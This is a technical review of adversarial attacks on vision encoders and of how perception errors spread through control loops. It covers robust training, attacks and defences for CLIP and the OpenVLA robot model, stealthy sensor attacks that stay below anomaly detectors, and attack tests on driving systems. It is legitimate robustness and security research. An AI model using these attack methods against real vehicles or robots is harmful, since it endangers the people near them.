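Bartoldson and colleagues trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, from generators of varying quality. They fitted the TRADES loss on attacked test images with

loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. B and E fall as the generated images improve.

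According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when more computation is available. Ten times the computation calls for about 3.0 times the parameters and 3.3 times the images. By this standard, the earlier record network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the earlier one. The best network in the study reached 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on unperturbed images.

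Smaller networks are useful when an encoder has to process a camera stream. According to the fit, a network half the recommended size takes only about 10% more training computation to reach the same loss.

The fit also predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect generated images. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, compared with somewhat more than 10²¹ for the best network, but that estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments. The plateau also comes partly from the formula, which includes a floor E on the loss. Another fit, without a floor, predicts a loss of 0.50 for one generator at 10²⁵ operations, already below the floors of 0.55 and 0.56 that the other fits give for the same images. The fits alone therefore don't establish a hard limit.

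Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. Three members of the team labelled the perturbed images and averaged about 64% correct, 25% lower than on the unperturbed versions. If people labelled all the other perturbed images correctly, their accuracy on the full perturbed test set would be 90.46%.

The researchers classed 727 perturbed images as invalid because too few of the labellers (the three people and GPT-4) could recognise the original class. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. RobustBench's budget is based on the assumption that changes of 8/255 leave the true label intact, but that assumption failed for about 7% of the test set. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

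The human labels came from only three members of the research team, and the attack targeted the network rather than the labellers. The agreement between 90.46% and the predicted plateau may be partly a coincidence, since the first comes from human labels and the second from a curve fitted to networks. But the invalid images are enough to show that 100% is the wrong target at this perturbation budget.

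### The highest current figures

Wu and colleagues have since reported higher accuracy with a transformer, ViT-L/2, which they trained for 10,000 epochs, so part of the gain over WideResNets may come from the longer training. A transformer about a third the size of WideResNet-70-16 reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs, compared with 70.69% for the WideResNet.

Wang tested a new head for trained networks, using surrogate models and the Square attack. The head classifies an image by the distance from its features to a typical feature vector for each class.

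| Dataset and budget | Network | Unperturbed | Under attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | AutoAttack |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet with distance head | 91.9% | 76.4% | Surrogates, Square |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Existing robust network | 78.5% | 58.3% | Surrogates, Square |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Same network with distance head | 78.0% | 60.6% | Surrogates, Square |

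These figures come from the papers, and RobustBench's ranking may differ. The highest accuracy under the standard attack is 74.97%. The figures for the distance head are not directly comparable, because an attack designed by someone else might find more errors. Wang's tests also measured 74.1% accuracy for the WideResNet without the new head, slightly higher than its accuracy under AutoAttack. The ImageNet tests used 5,000 images, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points.

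The distance head also computes some of its typical vectors from the other images in the same batch, so a robot that processes one frame at a time would use it under different conditions from those in the tests.

### Making a pretrained encoder robust

Training a large encoder from scratch against PGD takes a lot of compute, but an existing encoder can be fine-tuned on perturbed images with less. Two methods for fine-tuning CLIP this way constrain the perturbed image's embedding differently.

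TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses labels. It compares the embedding f(x + δ) with fixed embeddings of the class captions and solves

min over f of E[max over δ in S of CE(f(x + δ), y)],

where CE is the cross-entropy of CLIP's zero-shot prediction. This is ordinary adversarial training with captions as the classifier. Nothing in the loss keeps the embeddings close to their original values, so a head built for the old encoder may no longer work.

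FARE, which Schlarmann, Hein and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no labels. With f₀ as the original encoder, it solves

min over f of E[max over δ in S of ‖f(x + δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²].

The training target is the embedding that existing heads already expect, so that the encoder can replace CLIP in a vision-language model without retraining the language model.

FARE needs no separate term for unperturbed images, because δ = 0 is in S. If the distance in the formula is at most η for every allowed perturbation, the new embedding of the unperturbed image is also within η of the old one. In the earlier example with two captions, a shift of about 0.063 could change CLIP's answer, so η = 0.05 would be small enough to protect it. Training doesn't guarantee such a bound, because it lowers an average over the training images and PGD may miss the largest shift.

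The objective can also require one image to match two different embeddings. Suppose a perturbed image lies within the perturbation budget of two photographs whose original embeddings are a distance D apart. The new encoder gives that image a single embedding, which must be at least D/2 from one of the two targets. If the original encoder relies on fragile patterns to separate similar photographs, the new one cannot keep all of that separation and also be stable.

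### Fine-tuning a robot's visual encoder

*Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Koh and colleagues, 2025) applied a similar objective to OpenVLA, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. The attack, EDPA, places a visible patch of 50 × 50 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. The same patch has to work on many images. EDPA uses only the encoders to create a patch that changes the embeddings of the image's parts and disturbs their match with the instruction.

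The defence fine-tunes the visual encoder and leaves the rest of the model alone. It minimises

½‖f(x) − f₀(x)‖₂² + ½‖f(x ⊕ δ) − f₀(x)‖₂²,

where x ⊕ δ is the image with the patch pasted in. Unlike in FARE, the first term is necessary, because an image with a patch always differs from the original. Training used every intermediate patch from the attack, and a new random patch replaced the current one every 1,000 iterations so that the encoder would not adapt to just one.

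Xu and colleagues tested the model in LIBERO, a simulation with four sets of ten tasks, and ran each task 50 times with each of three random seeds. The table shows success rates calculated from their failure rates. UADA is an older attack that uses the whole model to push the robot's actions as far as possible from the correct ones.

| Tasks | No patch, before | No patch, after | EDPA, before | EDPA, after | UADA, before | UADA, after |
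|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9% | 82.1% | 0.0% | 60.6% | 1.1% | 34.6% |
| Object | 88.0% | 82.7% | 0.0% | 41.4% | 7.5% | 41.2% |
| Goal | 73.1% | 77.2% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 1.4% | 8.4% |
| Long | 51.9% | 51.0% | 0.0% | 8.8% | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Average | 74.7% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 34.2% | 2.6% | 21.7% |

Fine-tuning recovered nearly half of the original success rate under EDPA. Without a patch, it lowered average success only slightly, though success on the object tasks fell by about five points. The gain was smaller against UADA, which attacks the actions directly. On the long tasks, the robot still almost always failed under both attacks. If the patches were computed against the original encoder, new ones computed against the fine-tuned encoder would probably do more damage.

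Part of the gain may come from the encoder learning to ignore any patch in the image, not adversarial patterns in particular. Before fine-tuning, a patch of random noise lowered average success from 74.7% to 53.3%. After fine-tuning, the model succeeded on 72.9% of tasks with such a patch. Fine-tuning another copy on random patches would show how much of the improvement requires adversarial ones. The experiment also provides little evidence about invisible perturbations, since a patch covers only 5% of the image but can change those pixels completely.

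### Cleaning the image first

Input purification avoids adversarial training by leaving the encoder unchanged and using a generative model to remove the perturbation before the image reaches the encoder. Diffusion models can do this by adding noise to the image and then removing it step by step. Wang and colleagues note that the approach has shown promising accuracy under AutoAttack, but AutoAttack is a weak test of defences that run a long, random computation. Adaptive attacks had already defeated one earlier purifier, PixelDefend, and partly defeated another, Defense-GAN. Wang and colleagues cite later work in which attacks through other models or through the intermediate steps of the computation threatened defences of this kind. Diffusion-based purification also requires at least tens of times more computation for each prediction, which a robot would have to repeat for every camera frame.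 An adversarially trained encoder runs at the same speed as an ordinary one of the same size.

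## How perception errors move through a control loop

A controller uses the encoder's output to choose an action, and the action changes what the camera sees next. In a control problem, x is the state of the vehicle or robot, such as its distance from the centre of a lane, and no longer an image. Each step of the loop has four parts:

- the camera records the image h(xₜ)
- the encoder and its head produce an estimate x̂ₜ = xₜ + eₜ, where eₜ is the perception error
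- the controller chooses an action uₜ = π(x̂ₜ)
- the plant, the physical system under control, moves to the next state xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

An attack adds a perturbation to h(xₜ), which changes the error eₜ. Some errors occur without an attack. If perception gives two states the same estimate, that estimate cannot show which state is the true one, as *Learning Certifiably Robust Controllers Using Fragile Perception* (2022) points out.

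Robust accuracy does not measure how far such a loop will stray. It counts each image as right or wrong, whereas a distance estimate can be wrong by a centimetre or by ten metres. It also does not record the order of the errors, which matters because feedback may correct one bad estimate before the next arrives. An attack on one frame also changes the vehicle's movement, so later frames show a different scene. A test on recorded images misses this effect because the images stay the same whatever the controller does.

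### A loop with one state

The simplest example has a single number as its state:

x′ = ax + bu, with u = −k(x + e) and |e| ≤ η.

The controller tries to hold x at zero. Without control, a deviation grows if a is above 1 and shrinks if a is between 0 and 1. The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts. Substituting u gives

x′ = (a − bk)x − bke.

Each error therefore shifts the next state by −bke, and the loop multiplies that shift by a − bk at every later step. If |a − bk| < 1, old errors fade and the effect of the starting state disappears. Adding up the largest possible contributions gives the long-run limit

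|x| ≤ |bk|η/(1 − |a − bk|).

The table gives the long-run deviation for b = 1, in units of η. The random errors are +η or −η with equal probability at each step. The column for random errors gives the standard deviation of x.

| a | k | a − bk | Constant error | Alternating error | Random errors | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.29 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 1.29 |
| 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3.00 | 0.16 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
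| 1.2 | 1.9 | −0.7 | 1.12 | 6.33 | 2.66 | 6.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

When a − bk is positive, a constant error is the worst, because all the shifts it causes point the same way. When a − bk is negative, the controller overshoots and every shift changes sign at each step, so the worst error also alternates in sign. With k = 1.9, a constant error produces a deviation of 1.12η, while an alternating error of the same size produces 6.33η. An attack that maximises |e| separately on each frame does not favour the more harmful sequence.

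Random errors are again a poor test. They make k = 0.3 look like the best gain for the unstable plant, although its worst case is more than twice that of k = 0.9.

The number of bad frames can be just as misleading, because the effect of the errors also depends on their timing. Suppose 10 frames in every 100 have an error of η, all with the same sign, and the rest have none. With a = 1.2 and k = 0.3, the errors push the state to at most 0.46η if they are evenly spaced, but to 1.95η if all ten come one after another.

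### Why unstable plants amplify a constant error

With a constant error, the state settles at a distance of

bkη/(bk + 1 − a)

from zero, for positive bk. If a is above 1, the loop is stable only when bk exceeds a − 1. The denominator is then positive but smaller than the numerator, so the deviation is always larger than η. If a is below 1, it is always smaller.

The state can stay still only if the control action cancels the plant's own motion. An unstable plant keeps pushing the state away from zero, so the controller has to push back, which it does only if the estimated deviation has the correct sign. The perception error can therefore hide only part of the true deviation. A stable plant moves back towards zero by itself, which helps to counter the controller's false correction.

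For a = 1.2, the smallest worst case any gain can achieve is 1.2η, at bk = a. For a stable plant, lowering the gain can reduce the worst case to zero, but the plant then recovers more slowly from real disturbances. A designer who distrusts the camera can therefore turn down the gain on a stable plant, but an unstable plant needs camera feedback to stay upright or on course.

The limit also assumes that |e| ≤ η at every state the system reaches. An encoder usually meets such a bound only near the states in its training data. If the bound holds for |x| ≤ R, the state stays in that region as long as it starts there and the calculated limit is no larger than R. With η = 0.1 and R = 0.25, the gain of 0.9 meets this condition because its limit is 0.129. The gain of 0.3 has a limit of 0.3, which is larger than R, so the state could leave the region and reach places where the encoder makes larger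 errors.

PGD gives only a lower bound on the largest perception error, so its result cannot serve as η in a safety guarantee. Controllers designed for bounded perception error therefore need a proven upper bound.

### What filtering over time can correct

Most controllers do not act on a single estimate. A filter predicts the next state from a model of the plant and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement:

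new estimate = prediction + K(measurement − prediction).

A weight K of 0.5 halves the immediate effect of one bad frame and averages out errors that change sign. For a plant with a = 1.2, independent measurement errors with a standard deviation of 1 contribute 0.625 to the standard deviation of the filtered estimate.

A constant measurement error has the opposite effect. It produces an error of

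K/(1 − (1 − K)a)

times its size in the filtered estimate, which is 1.25 for the same plant and weight. The filter's prediction carries the old error forward, and the unstable model enlarges it. In the loop with k = 0.9, adding this filter moves the resting point from 1.29η to 1.61η. Filtering is therefore useful against noise but can make a persistent attack worse.

The Kalman filter uses the K that minimises the mean squared error for known levels of noise. For linear plants with Gaussian noise and a fixed K, *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2019) proves a trade-off between this accuracy and sensitivity, defined as the rate at which the filter's mean squared error rises with the variance of the measurement noise. The lowest achievable sensitivity strictly increases as the designer requires a smaller error under the expected noise.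 Of all the filters on this trade-off curve, the Kalman filter is the most accurate and the most sensitive. The main proof is for stable plants, but the result extends to unstable ones if every unstable motion shows up in the measurements.

In a scalar example with a = 0.8, where disturbances and measurement noise both have variance 1, the Kalman weight is about 0.58 and gives a mean squared error of 0.58, while a weight of 0.2 gives 1.15. If the measurement noise variance rises to 25 and the weights stay fixed, the errors become 9.6 and 2.8. Ignoring the camera gives an error of 2.8 at any level of measurement noise, so at variance 25 the filter with weight 0.2 gains nothing from the camera, and the Kalman filter's error is more than three times as large as it would be without the camera.

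Al Makdah and colleagues simulated a vehicle that follows a path using position estimates from a camera. The controller with the Kalman filter tracked the path better under the expected noise and worse when the noise variance was 25 times higher. They also compared six filters using perception errors from the driving simulator CARLA in clear and rainy weather. These errors were not Gaussian, but the most accurate filter was still the most sensitive.

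The theorem establishes less about pixel attacks than the paper's title suggests. It compares filters that receive the same camera estimates, so it does not imply that a more accurate encoder must be more fragile. It also concerns a change in the noise level, averaged over all the errors that the new noise might produce, which the researchers distinguish from a single worst-case perturbation.

### States that the camera barely shows

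Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Tradeoffs in Robust State Estimation*, studied an attack closer to PGD, which adds a chosen change to the measurements themselves. If y is the list of all measurements, a linear filter computes its estimate as Ly for some matrix L. The attacker may add any change with an ℓ2 norm of at most ε to the whole list. This raises the mean squared error by at least

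2ε·E[‖Lᵀ(x − Ly)‖₂],

and by at most ε²λ more than that, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of LᵀL. A filter that strongly magnifies its measurements therefore also magnifies the attack.

If a camera measures only position, a filter must estimate velocity from the difference between frames. If each position may be wrong by 0.1 m and the frames are 0.1 s apart, two errors with opposite signs can change the velocity estimate by 2 m/s. Using frames 1 s apart reduces this to 0.2 m/s, but the estimate then responds more slowly to a real change in speed.

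Control engineers call a state poorly observable if it has little effect on the measurements. Zhang and colleagues proved bounds on the extra error for the Kalman filter, and in their simulations the trade-off between ordinary and worst-case accuracy worsened as observability fell. A small neural network trained against 100 steps of PGD had roughly the same trade-off as a linear filter. PGD may have missed the network's worst errors, so its true trade-off could be worse. It is therefore not clear that replacing the linear filter with a learned one would avoid the problem.

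They also tested filters against sensor drift, a slow oscillation added to the measurements. The Kalman filter was the best of the four they compared without drift, but a filter designed for worst-case changes did substantially better than it when drift was added.

*Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extended the analysis to control. Poor controllability, meaning that the actions have little influence on some part of the state, also increases the performance lost in exchange for robustness. In a simulated two-state system, poor controllability and poor observability together worsened this trade-off more than either did alone. The proven bounds cover control with a fully known state and estimation without control, so the evidence for the combined effect comes only from simulation.

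One example is a cart that balances a pole by watching a single point on it. The lower the point, the less the measurement changes when the pole tilts. In simulations with the point at 0.95, 0.9 and 0.85 of the pole's length, performance worsened as the point moved down, and the robust controller's advantage over the standard one grew. These runs had no adversary. The robust controller did better because the designers had used a linear approximation of the pole's motion, and the approximation error acted like an unexpected disturbance.

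### Errors that look like normal operation

An anomaly detector compares each measurement with the model's prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is unusual. It can eventually detect a constant error in the unstable example, because an error of size η has the same effect on this difference as an extra push of (a − 1)η at every step. With η = 0.1 and a = 1.2, the push is 0.02. If ordinary disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.1, it takes about 225 steps for the average push to be three standard errors from zero.

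A growing error can leave almost no trace. Suppose the attacker subtracts an offset sₜ from the true state, so that the controller receives rₜ = xₜ − sₜ, and lets the offset follow the plant's own motion, sₜ₊₁ = asₜ. Then

rₜ₊₁ = axₜ − bkrₜ − asₜ = (a − bk)rₜ.

The estimates follow the same equation as in a normal, stable loop, and ordinary disturbances affect them as usual. But the true state is xₜ = rₜ + sₜ, and the offset sₜ grows without limit when a is above 1. With a = 1.2 and a first offset of 0.001, the offset exceeds 1 after 38 steps.

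The only irregularity is the first offset, which looks like a disturbance that differs by 0.001 from the real one. With the same disturbances as before and otherwise exact measurements, even the best possible detector's true alarm rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most 0.4 percentage points.

Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic proved in *Resiliency of Perception-Based Controllers Against Attacks* (2022) that similar attacks exist for systems that combine camera images with other sensor readings, and extended these results in *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2024). The attacker replaces each image with one that the camera would have recorded at the false state and adjusts the other readings to match.

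Their definition of an undetectable attack is strict. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) notes that "stealthy" has had several meanings, including an attack that exactly reproduces one detector's usual alarm rate. Khazraei and colleagues instead require that no detector of any kind, at any time, has a true-alarm rate more than ρ above its false-alarm rate. This holds if

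KL(Q ‖ P) ≤ log(1/(1 − ρ²)),

where P and Q are the probability distributions of the whole measurement history without and with the attack. For ρ = 0.05, the divergence must be at most 0.0025.

The attack can drive the state of a linear plant with a linear controller arbitrarily far away. The main conditions are that the plant is unstable without control, that the controller stabilises it, and that the perception error is at most γ near the operating point. How well the attack stays hidden depends on γ and how long the attack lasts, because small differences in perception error add up. A smaller first offset is harder to notice but takes longer to grow, so for a fixed γ there is no perfect guarantee that the attack stays hidden.

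Attacks on non-linear systems need further conditions, which are easier to meet when the controlled system returns quickly to its operating point, because the false measurements then soon stop differing from normal ones. A very unstable plant also shortens the attack. Some of the attacks require a good running estimate of the true state. Others use only the plant's equations, but for non-linear plants their guarantee weakens as the intended damage grows.

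The designer of an unstable system therefore faces a trade-off. In the scalar example, raising the gain from 0.3 to 0.9 makes the loop converge faster and cuts its worst response to bounded errors from 3η to 1.29η. But for non-linear plants, the same kind of improvement can make an undetectable attack easier.

In a lane-keeping simulation at 25 m/s, Khazraei and colleagues used two common detectors, both set to a false-alarm rate of 5%. One tests the size of the current prediction error and the other accumulates evidence over time. Over 1,000 runs, the attack moved the car away from the centre of its lane without changing the average number of alarms. The attack began with a heading offset of 0.001 radians, a tenth of the heading sensor's standard deviation. By the model's equations, the hidden sideways offset grows by 2.5 cm per second, so it takes about 40 seconds to reach a metre. In a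 second simulation, the plant was an inverted pendulum, which is unstable in the stronger sense. The attack made the pendulum fall into the unsafe range while prediction errors remained similar to normal ones.

These attackers are much more powerful than the usual PGD attacker. They know the plant's equations, control the camera's output and can rewrite the whole image. The attack works only if the offset keeps growing, so a limit on |e| stops it. A limit on pixel changes stops it only if that limit also keeps the estimate from moving far. If PGD can move an encoder's estimate anywhere with pixel changes of at most 8/255, the same attack would work with images that look unchanged.

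The conditions are also sufficient but not necessary, and Khazraei and colleagues caution that a system that fails them may still be vulnerable. The offset in the scalar example dies away for a = 0.8, but this rules out only that one attack.

### What other sensors add

A sensor that the attacker does not control makes it possible to distinguish the true state from the false one. In the scalar example, suppose a second sensor measures x with a standard deviation of 0.1. The two readings differ by the hidden offset, which exceeds three standard deviations after 32 steps, only six steps before it reaches 1. A detector that accumulates the differences could respond earlier.

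When two sensors disagree, the disagreement does not show which one is wrong. Averaging them equally halves the effect of a false camera estimate but does not remove it. With three sensors, if an attacker alters only one, the median always stays within the range of the two unaltered readings. This protection requires sensors that measure the same quantity and fail independently. Three cameras that feed the same encoder may all make the same error, and a wheel-speed sensor cannot directly reveal a false lane position because it does not measure position.

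The defender can also change the controller. Umsonst and Sandberg (2021), in *Experimental evaluation of sensor attacks and defense mechanisms in feedback systems*, tested a stealthy sensor attack experimentally. Integral action, which makes the controller respond to accumulated past errors, slowed the attacker and exposed any attacker who did not know the controller's internal state perfectly. Detectors with memory reduced the damage, and injecting noise into the controller revealed otherwise hidden attacks.

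Neither integral action nor added noise would expose the growing offset in the scalar example, because the false reading is the true reading minus sₜ and still responds normally to everything the controller does. However, the attacker needs a good model of the plant. An attacker who believed that a was 1.1 instead of 1.2 would add an unexplained change of 0.1sₜ to the readings at each step, which reaches one standard deviation of the ordinary disturbances when the offset reaches 1.

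## Tests that perturb each camera frame

The most direct way to use PGD against a control system is to attack each frame as it arrives. At time step t, the camera records a frame oₜ, the attack finds a perturbation δₜ within the budget, and the encoder receives oₜ + δₜ. The controller acts on the encoder's output, the vehicle or robot moves, and the attack repeats on the next frame. Each search uses only the current frame. The next section covers attacks that plan across time.

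### Choosing what to maximise

Frames from a moving car have no labels for the correct action, so the attack usually maximises the distance between the system's outputs on the original and perturbed frames, as in the label-free attacks on encoders. The output can be the encoder's features, an estimate such as the distance to the car ahead, or the action. A loss on features requires access only to the encoder, while a loss on actions requires gradients through the whole model. In *When Alignment Fails*, Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the ℓ2 distance between a robot's actions for one attack. For another, they use the change in cosine similarity between each part of the image and each word of the instruction.

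Such a search again needs a random start. The distance also ignores direction, so maximising the squared change in a steering angle may push a car left on one frame and right on the next. Maximising the angle itself always pushes the car the same way. In the one-state loop with a gain of 0.9, a constant error moved the state almost twice as far as an alternating one, so a test that ignores direction can underestimate how far a car would drift.

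### Fresh and fixed perturbations

Computing a new perturbation for each frame lets the attack look for the most damaging one for that frame, but it must finish before the next frame arrives. ADVLA, an attack on robot models by Zhang and colleagues, takes about 0.06 seconds per PGD step on an H100, a data-centre GPU. Six steps take about 0.36 seconds, so the attack can process fewer than three frames per second. UADA, an older attack on robot actions, optimises a fixed patch in advance. This took about 15 hours on the same GPU for one set of tasks, but the patch then needs no further optimisation.

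Other attacks fall between these two. CAP-Attack carries its perturbation over from the previous frame and adjusts it to the position and size of the vehicle ahead. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests it alongside other methods. *Off the Rails* (2026), a study of driving planners, compares a separate perturbation for each scene with a single patch for a whole recorded drive.

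A simulator can pause while the attack runs, which gives the attacker unlimited time. On a real vehicle, a slow attack either delays the controller or produces a perturbation for a frame that has already passed.

### Measuring the consequences

A closed-loop test should measure outcomes that matter, such as collisions, lane departures, completed tasks or the total reward in a game. Scores that combine several events can obscure what happened. *Off the Rails* uses a planning score that falls to zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. Its attack success rate counts every scene in which the score fell at all, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.89 counts as much as a crash. The study also reports collision and off-road rates, which are easier to interpret.

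Any failure rate measured under attack needs two controls: runs without an attack and runs with random noise of the same size. Driving agents and robots often fail even when they are not attacked.

### Early tests on games and steering

The first tests on game-playing policies ran in a closed loop. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Sandy Huang and colleagues used FGSM to perturb the frames of four Atari games, treating the policy's preferred action as the correct label. Scores fell substantially for policies trained with three learning algorithms, even when the changes were too small for a person to notice.

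Early work on driving used recorded images. *Are Self-Driving Cars Secure?* (2019) attacked two networks that predict a steering angle, treating the task first as classification (left, right or straight) and then as regression, measured by mean squared error. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Autonomous Driving Models*, tested five attacks and four defences on steering models and found regression models as vulnerable as classifiers. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD2*, point out that the 2020 study counted an attack as successful when the angle changed by more than a threshold, whether or not the car would have broken a traffic rule.

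A steering error can be harmless or dangerous depending on how long it lasts, which a test on separate images does not measure. Suppose a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m travels at 15 m/s and an attack turns its front wheels by 2°. If the error lasts one frame of 0.05 seconds, the car moves sideways by less than half a centimetre, and the controller can correct the small change in heading. After a full second of the same error, the car has moved about 1.5 m sideways, which is enough to leave most lanes.

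### Stop signs: component success and system failure

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, measured how the same attacks affected both object detectors and a simulated car. The attacks were printed patches on stop signs, not a new perturbation for each frame. They filmed the signs from 45 m to 4 m away and recorded how often each detector missed them. They then simulated a car with a tracker, a planner and a controller, whose detector missed the sign at those rates, and ran each setting ten times.

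None of the five published combinations of attack and detector made the car pass the stop line, although the best had a component success rate of 71.2%. Wang and colleagues then redesigned two of the attacks. The table gives the average share of frames in which the detector missed the sign. The critical distances are those at which a miss can still affect whether the car stops. The last column omits speeds at which the car failed to stop even for an unaltered sign.

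| Attack and detector | Version | Missed, all distances | Missed, critical distances | Runs past the stop line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | Original | 71.2% | 33.1% | 0% at 25 mph |
| RP₂, YOLO v2 | Redesigned | 87.8% | 84.6% | 100% at 25 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | Original | 53.3% | 33.8% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v3 | Redesigned | 70.4% | 65.6% | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
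| FTE, YOLO v5 | Original | 41.0% | 26.6% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph |
| FTE, YOLO v5 | Redesigned | 62.3% | 57.4% | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

The 10% result required a further change to the patch.

The original attacks failed because they worked mainly at long range, and a car only has to detect the sign by the time it must brake. At 30 mph the braking distance was about 15 m, and between 15 and 20 m one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90.4% of frames. The tracker kept the sign in memory through the few frames where the detector missed it.

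The 71.2% figure also overstates the patch's effect on the detector. The average counts distances beyond 20 m as attack successes, although YOLO v2 did not recognise even an unaltered sign at those distances. The miss rate for the unaltered sign, calculated the same way, was 66.4%, so the patch added only about five percentage points.

The redesigned attack trained the patch only for the critical distances and sampled each sign size in proportion to how often a camera would see it, whereas the earlier attacks had sampled all sizes equally. A sign of width L at distance D is s = fL/D pixels wide, where f is the camera's focal length in pixels. At constant speed, the number of frames that show the sign at a given size is proportional to 1/s², so small sizes are the most common.

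The redesign raised the overall miss rates by 17 to 21 percentage points, but the average share of runs in which the vehicle crossed the stop line rose from zero to about 70%. Much of this jump is due to the tracker, which in one common configuration drops an object after six consecutive misses. If the object is missed in each frame independently with probability p, the probability of six misses in a row is p⁶, which is 1.6% at p = 0.5 and 53% at p = 0.9.

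The simulation made the same assumption, dropping detections at random at the measured rate. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real misses probably cluster, which makes long runs of misses more likely. The original attacks might therefore do somewhat better on a road. Zero failures in ten runs is also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

The result also depends on the car's braking and tracker settings. At 35 mph, the original attack on YOLO v5 never succeeded when the car braked at 6 m/s². When the car braked at 3.4 m/s², the attack succeeded in 20% of runs with one common tracker setting and 50% with another. The gentler braking raises the stopping distance from about 20 m to 36 m, so the car must detect the sign from farther away. The patch hid the sign in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 m, but in only 12% between 20 and 25 m.

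The gap was smaller for pedestrians. With YOLO v5 as the detector, an unmodified published T-shirt pattern designed to hide its wearer led to collisions in 0%, 10% and 60% of runs at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The redesigned pattern raised these rates to 70%, 80% and 90%.

### Distance errors on recorded drives

Chen and colleagues attacked Supercombo, the network that the open-source driver-assistance system OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. They perturbed only the part of each frame that showed that car. For cars within 20 m, Auto-PGD caused an average error of 34.45 m, compared with 18.34 m for FGSM and 0.30 m for random noise. For cars 20 to 80 m away, the average error under Auto-PGD was about 8 m.

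These errors made the car ahead seem farther away than it was, so a controller might not brake for it. Unlike the stop-sign patches, the attack was strongest at close range, where a driver-assistance system has the least time to recover. But the test used recorded video, so it could not measure how often these errors would cause a collision.

The same study found that Auto-PGD barely affected a YOLOv8 stop-sign detector. The detector's average precision was 95.1% under Auto-PGD, 72.7% under FGSM and 70.5% under random noise. If the perturbations were of similar size, a working Auto-PGD attack should have lowered precision the most and random noise the least, so the 95.1% is poor evidence of robustness.

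Several defences reduced the distance error at close range but introduced errors at longer range. Training on a mixture of attacks reduced the error within 20 m under Auto-PGD to 5.84 m. But when the image contained random noise, the retrained network judged cars 60–80 m away to be 43 m too close on average, which could make a car brake for no reason. Randomly resizing and padding the image reduced the close-range error to 5.04 m, but under the same attack it made cars 60–80 m away seem about 21 m too close.

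Cleaning the image with a diffusion model reduced the close-range error to 4.98 m but took one to two seconds per image, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 25 to 50 m. The retrained networks were tested on images that the attacks had already generated, so their figures do not cover an attacker who adapts to the new network.

### Driving agents in CARLA

Sahu and colleagues tested complete driving agents in the CARLA simulator on a 1,130 m route with dense traffic. The agents Transfuser and Interfuser combine cameras with lidar, a laser range sensor, but the attacks changed only the camera images. The attacks did not use the agents' gradients. One blurred the image, another added coloured strips that imitate electromagnetic interference, and a third used a small ℓ∞ perturbation to make object detectors detect objects that were not there.

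The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a completed route with one of each scores 42. The columns show how often the attack changed a frame, at 20 frames per second.

| Agent and attack | Every frame | Every 4th | Every 11th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfuser, blur | 0.1 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
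| Transfuser, false objects, ε = 4 | 23.4 | 1.1 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, false objects, ε = 8 | 5.4 | 21.6 | 60.0 |
| Transfuser, strong strips | 0.3 | 100.0 | 21.6 |
| Interfuser, blur | 1.5 | 26.1 | 70.0 |
| Interfuser, false objects, ε = 4 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, false objects, ε = 8 | 50.0 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| Interfuser, strong strips | 60.0 | 12.6 | 100.0 |

Without an attack, Transfuser scored 100 and Interfuser 74.2. Interfuser broke no rules in that run but drove so cautiously that it ran out of time.

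Transfuser hit at least one vehicle in all six tests that perturbed one frame in eleven, including two with weaker strips that the table omits. An average over separate images would hardly change at that rate, because 91% of frames are untouched. But a brief error at a critical moment can put the car in a position from which it cannot recover, even if later frames are clean.

The individual scores are much less reliable than this overall pattern. Each probably comes from a single run, because the scores closely match whole numbers of violations. If so, the difference between 100 and 60 is one collision, and Sahu and colleagues note that slight changes in control and randomness in the simulator can alter the surrounding traffic. Interfuser scored higher with the coloured strips than without them in three of nine tests. Repeating the runs, including the clean ones, would show how much of the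 variation comes from chance.

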